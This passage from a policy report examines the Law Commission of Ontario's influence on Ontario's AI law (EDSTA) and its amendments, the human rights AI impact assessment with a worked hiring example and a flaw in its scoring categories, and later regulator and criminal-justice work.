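- Amendment 11 would have required a process for complaints about AI systems, and records of those complaints.
- Amendment 12 would have banned a list of uses, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet, and predictive policing based solely on profiling.

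Brian Riddell, who gave most of the government's replies, argued that these changes duplicated existing rules or took away flexibility. He also warned that disclosing details about AI systems could help hackers. Glover answered that the amendment would only require that people know when they are dealing with AI. Neither description was quite accurate, because section 5 already contained a general duty to inform the public and the amendment mainly added disclosure of the compliance results. Some of those results might expose a weakness, but the amendment left the details to regulations, which could have protected sensitive information.

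Riddell had a better case against amendment 12. The first item on its list was "automated decision making", with no exception for simple or harmless decisions. Read literally, it would have stopped a public body covered by section 5 from using AI to approve a straightforward application automatically. The LCO wanted stricter rules for riskier systems and public consultation on what to prohibit, and had not asked for this ban. The other items were narrower, but the committee could not accept some and reject the rest because they were all in one amendment. Section 5 then passed unchanged.

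The last NDP amendment would have added human rights to the preamble. The chair, Lorne Coe, ruled it out of order because a committee at that stage can make substantive changes to a preamble only if its other amendments require them. The same rule would probably have blocked the LCO's first recommendation, which was also a change to the preamble. The LCO's best chance of getting human rights into the Act was therefore through the operative sections, where the committee had already rejected every attempt to add them.

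Finlay's testimony came up again before the final vote. Brian Saunderson, a government member, cited Finlay as an expert who thought human rights principles did not need to be in the statute. Glover insisted that Finlay had agreed to include them. The testimony partly supported both members. Asked whether the IPC's principles should be in the Act, Finlay had said "potentially, yes" for the AI provisions, and only later called existing rights law sufficient. Most of Finlay's prepared remarks had been about cyber security, so Finlay was not an especially strong authority on AI for either side.

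The votes are also weak evidence of the LCO's influence on the opposition. Glover repeatedly credited the IPC for the amendments, and members mentioned the LCO by name only twice that day, once for its support of a human rights framework and once in a list of witnesses. The amendments shared the LCO's general aims of transparency, human rights protection and risk assessment, but so did the IPC's recommendations. None of the 30 amendments would have created an AI registry, an AI commissioner or a two-year public review of EDSTA, and none mentioned procedural fairness. Even if the committee had passed all 30, it would have been hard to trace a particular clause to the LCO.

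### Suing over a government AI system

Under one of its own clauses, EDSTA also does not create a private law duty of care. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone, and a person suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them one. If a regulation required the benefits ministry to check its software for errors and the ministry did not do so, the recipient who lost her apartment could not rely on EDSTA alone to show that the ministry owed her such a duty.

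The EDSTA clause moves away from the LCO's 2022 advice that Ontario should not use its Crown liability statute to block claims over AI. It does not directly reject that advice, because it concerns only duties created by the new Act. The recipient could still try to show that the ministry owed her a duty for some other reason, but she would face the older statute's limits on negligence claims. EDSTA gives her no new way to recover her losses, and on this point the government could not say that it was leaving the details to regulations.

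### Regulations since the Act passed

By March 2026 the government had made regulations under EDSTA on cyber security and children's data, but not on AI. Without an AI regulation, section 5 still imposed no duties on anyone, sixteen months after the legislature had passed it. Ministries and provincial agencies had to follow the directive, but hospitals, school boards and municipal police forces had no AI duties under either the directive or EDSTA.

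This delay weakens the government's main argument at the hearings. Government members had defended the short statute by saying that regulations would let the province respond quickly, and Sarrazin had pressed witnesses on the need to act. Had the Act itself included a few duties that did not depend on regulations, such as the LCO's proposed notice to people affected by AI decisions, those duties could have applied much sooner.

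At the first hearing, Saunderson had asked whether the new human rights impact assessment from the LCO and the OHRC would help in drafting regulations to supply the missing rules. Patricia DeGuire, the OHRC's chief commissioner, said it would, but she still wanted the principles in the Act because they would last longer than any particular tool.

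## The human rights impact assessment and later work, from November 2024

The LCO and the OHRC launched the human rights AI impact assessment (HRIA) on 6 November 2024. It is a questionnaire that helps an organisation work out whether an AI system discriminates and what to do if it does. The LCO had called for such an assessment in 2022, and it could carry out this proposal without a government, which was not true of most of its AI proposals. Eight days after the launch, DeGuire told the committee that the HRIA would help with the regulations.

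*Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* (Lindsay and Thomas, 2025) explains why the LCO thought people needed the HRIA. In its consultations, the LCO found that many people had little experience with human rights law or misunderstood it. Many organisations were writing their own rules for AI, but these often left out human rights or relied on foreign laws and international ethics norms. Lindsay and Thomas call the HRIA the first such assessment to use Canadian human rights law specifically.

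The Canadian Human Rights Commission, which receives discrimination complaints against federal bodies and federally regulated companies such as banks and airlines, played a smaller role. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's launch announcement, *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies* (2024), lists the Canadian commission as a contributor. Lindsay and Thomas write that the LCO worked closely with the Canadian commission, but they don't say what it contributed.

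### How the assessment works

The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), by the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, is a form that organisations fill in themselves for AI systems they build, buy or use. It recommends a team with technical, legal, human rights and business expertise, and experience of community advocacy. The team should do the assessment when the idea for the system first comes up, before anyone outside the organisation uses it, within 90 days of a material change, and once a year. Part A has 26 questions about the system's effects, and Part B has 33 about reducing harm.

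Suppose a company trains software on the records of its successful employees to score new job applicants. In a trial on 200 old applications, the software recommends interviews for 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women.

The company first writes down what the software is for, who could benefit or be harmed, and why it prefers AI to the alternatives (questions 1–4). It then works out whether the system is high risk (questions 5–13). A system is high risk if it influences decisions and also does at least one of the following: works in an area that human rights law covers, uses biometrics, tracks behaviour, or can influence people on a large scale. It is also high risk if the area has a history of discrimination concerns or if the system could affect a historically disadvantaged group. The hiring software easily qualifies, so the company has to check whether it discriminates.

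The company next looks at its test results (questions 14–17). The two commissions give no percentage at which a gap becomes discrimination, but the pattern must be significant and not the result of chance. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would appear only about once in a hundred trials. The company also has to find out which factors produce the gap. It might discover that the software lowers people's scores for breaks in their work history. The commissions give such breaks as an example of a proxy for sex, because women are more likely to take time off for childcare.

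A company that doesn't record its applicants' sex or race can't run this test. The commissions say such a company is in "a precarious position" and should consider acting as if the system did discriminate. Not knowing whether a system discriminates is no defence under human rights law, even if the company blames privacy rules for its lack of data.

Questions 20–22 deal with exceptions. The software was not meant to advance a disadvantaged group, so the answer to question 20 is no. The answer to question 21, whether exclusion harms people, is yes, because they lose a chance at a job. Question 22 is whether the company has a justifiable reason for the difference. The company would need evidence that using another system, or no system, would cause it undue hardship in health, safety or cost. Its staff could go on reading applications, so the answer is no. The last four questions cover accessibility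 and children.

The answers place the system in one of six categories:

| Category | Situation | Main advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Not high risk | Reassess yearly and after a meaningful change |
| II | Sensitive area, but no influence on decisions | Monitor for changes in the system or its use |
| III | High risk, no difference in treatment found | Keep testing and use Part B |
| IV | High risk, unable to test properly | Act as if treatment differs and improve the testing |
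| V | High risk, difference fits a legal exception | Get legal advice, keep testing and use Part B |
| VI | High risk, difference not justified | Consider limiting or abandoning the system, and use all of Part B |

The hiring software clearly belongs in category VI, but a mistake in the form puts it in category V. Category VI requires a "no" to all three exception questions, and a single "yes" is enough for category V. The company answered "yes" to question 21 because rejection harms applicants, so, read literally, the form excuses the software because of the harm it does. The note under question 22 is also backwards, since it describes a difference with no justifiable reason as "likely not discrimination".

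The surrounding explanations make the intended meaning clear, and a human rights lawyer would probably notice the problem. But the LCO hoped the tool would help people with no training in human rights law. Even DLA Piper's *Ontario Human Rights Commission publishes Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Tool* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, repeats the note under question 22 without correcting it.

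If the company reads the form as the commissions presumably intended, it should consider dropping the software. Otherwise it works through Part B, which covers who is responsible for fixing the problem, what to tell applicants, whether the training data are representative, whom to consult, and whether an independent party has audited the system. The company also has to choose and defend a measure of fairness, which was the difficulty with COMPAS. It might then retrain the software to ignore breaks in work history, test it again and return to Part A. If the gap is gone, the software moves to category III.

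The company could also ignore the result and launch the software. The HRIA has no penalties, so a rejected applicant would have to bring a human rights claim. If she did, the company could not use the completed assessment as a defence.

### Limits and criticism

Organisations use the HRIA voluntarily and assess themselves, and Lindsay and Thomas admit that both are problems. Some people the LCO consulted thought a voluntary tool would encourage "ethics washing", in which a company advertises its ethics without seriously complying with the law. Others worried that detailed requirements would deter innovation or fit some sectors badly. The LCO wants legislation to require an assessment but leave the details to standards and policies, much as it recommended for Bill 194.

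It also calls for outside review of high-risk systems, with some government oversight, because private auditors may not be independent. This seems right because, in the example, the company that wants the software also decides whether giving it up would be an undue hardship.

Some companies asked for a passing grade or licence that they could publicise or rely on if someone challenged their system. The LCO refused, reasoning that a check before launch should not excuse discrimination afterwards, and offered the six categories as a compromise. Lindsay and Thomas also concede that an assessment can go out of date as a system changes, that organisations can complete one in bad faith, and that no single form can adequately cover every kind of AI. Some of the people they consulted thought the assessment would be too onerous for small organisations.

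Human rights experts complained early on that the tool covers only discrimination. Lindsay and Thomas reply that other assessments already cover privacy and data security, that some Charter rights bind only governments, and that a form covering everything would be too long or too vague. These are good reasons, but the benefits software that wrongly averaged people's wages could still pass the HRIA's discrimination questions if its mistakes affected every group equally.

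Deciding how much organisations should disclose is also hard. The LCO wants the law to require public bodies to post at least a summary of each assessment. Companies told it they might not do an assessment if they had to publish the risks they found. DLA Piper's advice suggests this worry is real. The firm recommends that organisations consider getting legal advice before they start, partly to protect legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A form recording that the software picked half as many women as men would help a woman suing the company. But if lawyers keep the forms confidential, the public learns little from them.

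DLA Piper also warns that a tribunal may not accept what a business considers a justifiable reason, and that a program meant to help a disadvantaged group may not meet the legal test for such a program. The HRIA already tells users to get expert advice on both points.

### Who has used it?

The clearest documented influence is at the University of Waterloo, whose *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025) describes the HRIA as "needed and valuable" but says it would be difficult to apply to education, and so provides a new version. Teachers describe an AI tool's purpose, users and context, then plan how to collect feedback. The guide treats grading and admissions tools as high risk and adds questions about learning outcomes. Waterloo also has a companion version, *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Students* (2025).

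The Waterloo guides show that someone took the LCO's work seriously enough to rebuild it. The educators' quick-start guide uses a pizza-ordering app as its worked example, and the guides do not show that the university has assessed a particular system.

Other evidence shows only that people knew about the HRIA. AMCTO, Ontario's association of municipal managers, clerks and treasurers, told members in a notice titled *Human Rights AI Assessment Tool* that the tool may help them, and added it to a resource page. The notice does not report that any municipality has used the tool.

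The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) goes further in its annual report, *Cultivating a Culture of Dignity and Respect* (2025), writing that organisations in Ontario, elsewhere in Canada and abroad "are incorporating the HRIA into their AI governance activities". It names none of them, and "incorporating" could mean anything from completing the form to borrowing a few questions. The report also counts 3,518 views of the tool on social media, about a sixth as many as for the OHRC's campaign on anti-Black racism in schools. The OHRC's *Celebrating 65 years of advancing human rights in Ontario* (2026) again promotes the HRIA without naming a user.

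A web search found no named government, police service or company that had completed an assessment. Some may exist, since nobody has to publish them. Carters' *AI Update*, a law firm newsletter, predicted that wide adoption would depend on regulation and on the people involved. Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to assess risks, but Lindsay and Thomas note that it does not explicitly require an impact assessment, so ministries can comply without using the HRIA.

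### The regulators' principles of 2026

On 21 January 2026 the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out six principles for organisations that use AI. They closely match the list that Kosseim had wanted the legislature to put in EDSTA. An endnote links to the HRIA and credits the LCO as its co-author. Under the accountability principle, the regulators call for human rights impact assessments at the outset, and the HRIA is the obvious tool for doing them.

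The principles seem to have come from elsewhere. In a letter to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet and head of Ontario's public service, the two commissioners write that the principles build on a joint statement they made in May 2023, eighteen months before the HRIA came out (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, 2026). The letter mentions that the OHRC "co-developed" the HRIA but does not name the LCO.

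The endnote is good evidence that the regulators recommend the tool, but it does little to show that the LCO shaped their thinking, because the OHRC co-wrote both documents and had good reason to promote its own work.

The principles may still make the HRIA matter more. Mondaq's *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) describes them as unenforceable recommendations, but reports that the regulators have said they will use the principles when assessing organisations. A hospital under investigation might have to explain why it did no human rights assessment, though it could have used a form other than the HRIA. Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence* reports that the commissioners considered the guidance urgent because the province had still not finished its AI regulations.

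### Court rules and the federal AI strategy

In October 2025 the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) announced a submission to the AI subcommittee of the Civil Rules Committee, which makes procedural rules for Ontario's civil courts. The submission was about how rules on AI evidence could promote access to justice. It is unclear whether any rule resulted. Even if one did, the submission's influence on it would be uncertain unless the rule matched something distinctive in the submission or the committee explained where it got the idea.

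The federal government was also consulting on a new AI strategy that autumn. In October 2025, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) sent a submission asking for human rights to be central to the strategy. The submission was the OHRC's own work, and the OHRC's account of it does not mention the LCO. It is unclear whether the LCO contributed separately, so a strategy that followed the OHRC's advice would be poor evidence of the LCO's influence.

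### Back to criminal justice

In April 2025 the LCO returned to the subject of its 2020 report with an introduction and four issue papers, on police, bail and sentencing, trials, and oversight. The authors included Gideon Christian and people from Legal Aid Ontario, the defence bar, the Ministry of the Attorney General, the IPC and the OHRC. The advisers included a Toronto police official and staff from the office of the Superior Court's chief justice.

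The Law Commission of Ontario's *Executive Summary and Consultation Questions* (2025) repeats the commission's 2020 argument that litigation cannot replace regulation. Its strongest new evidence is that only two of Ontario's 53 police services, Toronto and Durham, appeared to have policies specifically on AI. Toronto's policy rules out "extreme risk" uses such as mass surveillance. The Toronto force had disclosed five AI systems and rated one of them, which matches faces to mugshots, as high risk. However, the force rated its own systems, and this reliance on self-assessment is also the main weakness of the human rights impact assessment.

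The other 51 services have no AI policy that would prevent them from adopting real-time facial recognition. They would still have to obey the Charter and other existing law, but the number of services without such a policy is a good reason for a provincial standard. The LCO also repeated its claim that EDSTA does not apply to criminal justice, which is wrong about most policing.

*Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI* (Burns, 2025) reported the launch through an interview with Fritsch and quoted no outside critics. The LCO took written submissions until 7 July and held roundtables, including one in Vancouver on facial recognition. These discussions are hard to use as evidence of support because the LCO's *Toronto Roundtable Report* (2025) warns readers not to attribute its views to any participant or treat them as a consensus.

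Fritsch had expected to make final recommendations by late 2025 or early 2026, but the Law Commission of Ontario's final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), came out in October 2026. It makes 29 recommendations, according to the Commission's *Project Overview*. As of early December, governments had been able to act on them for less than three months.
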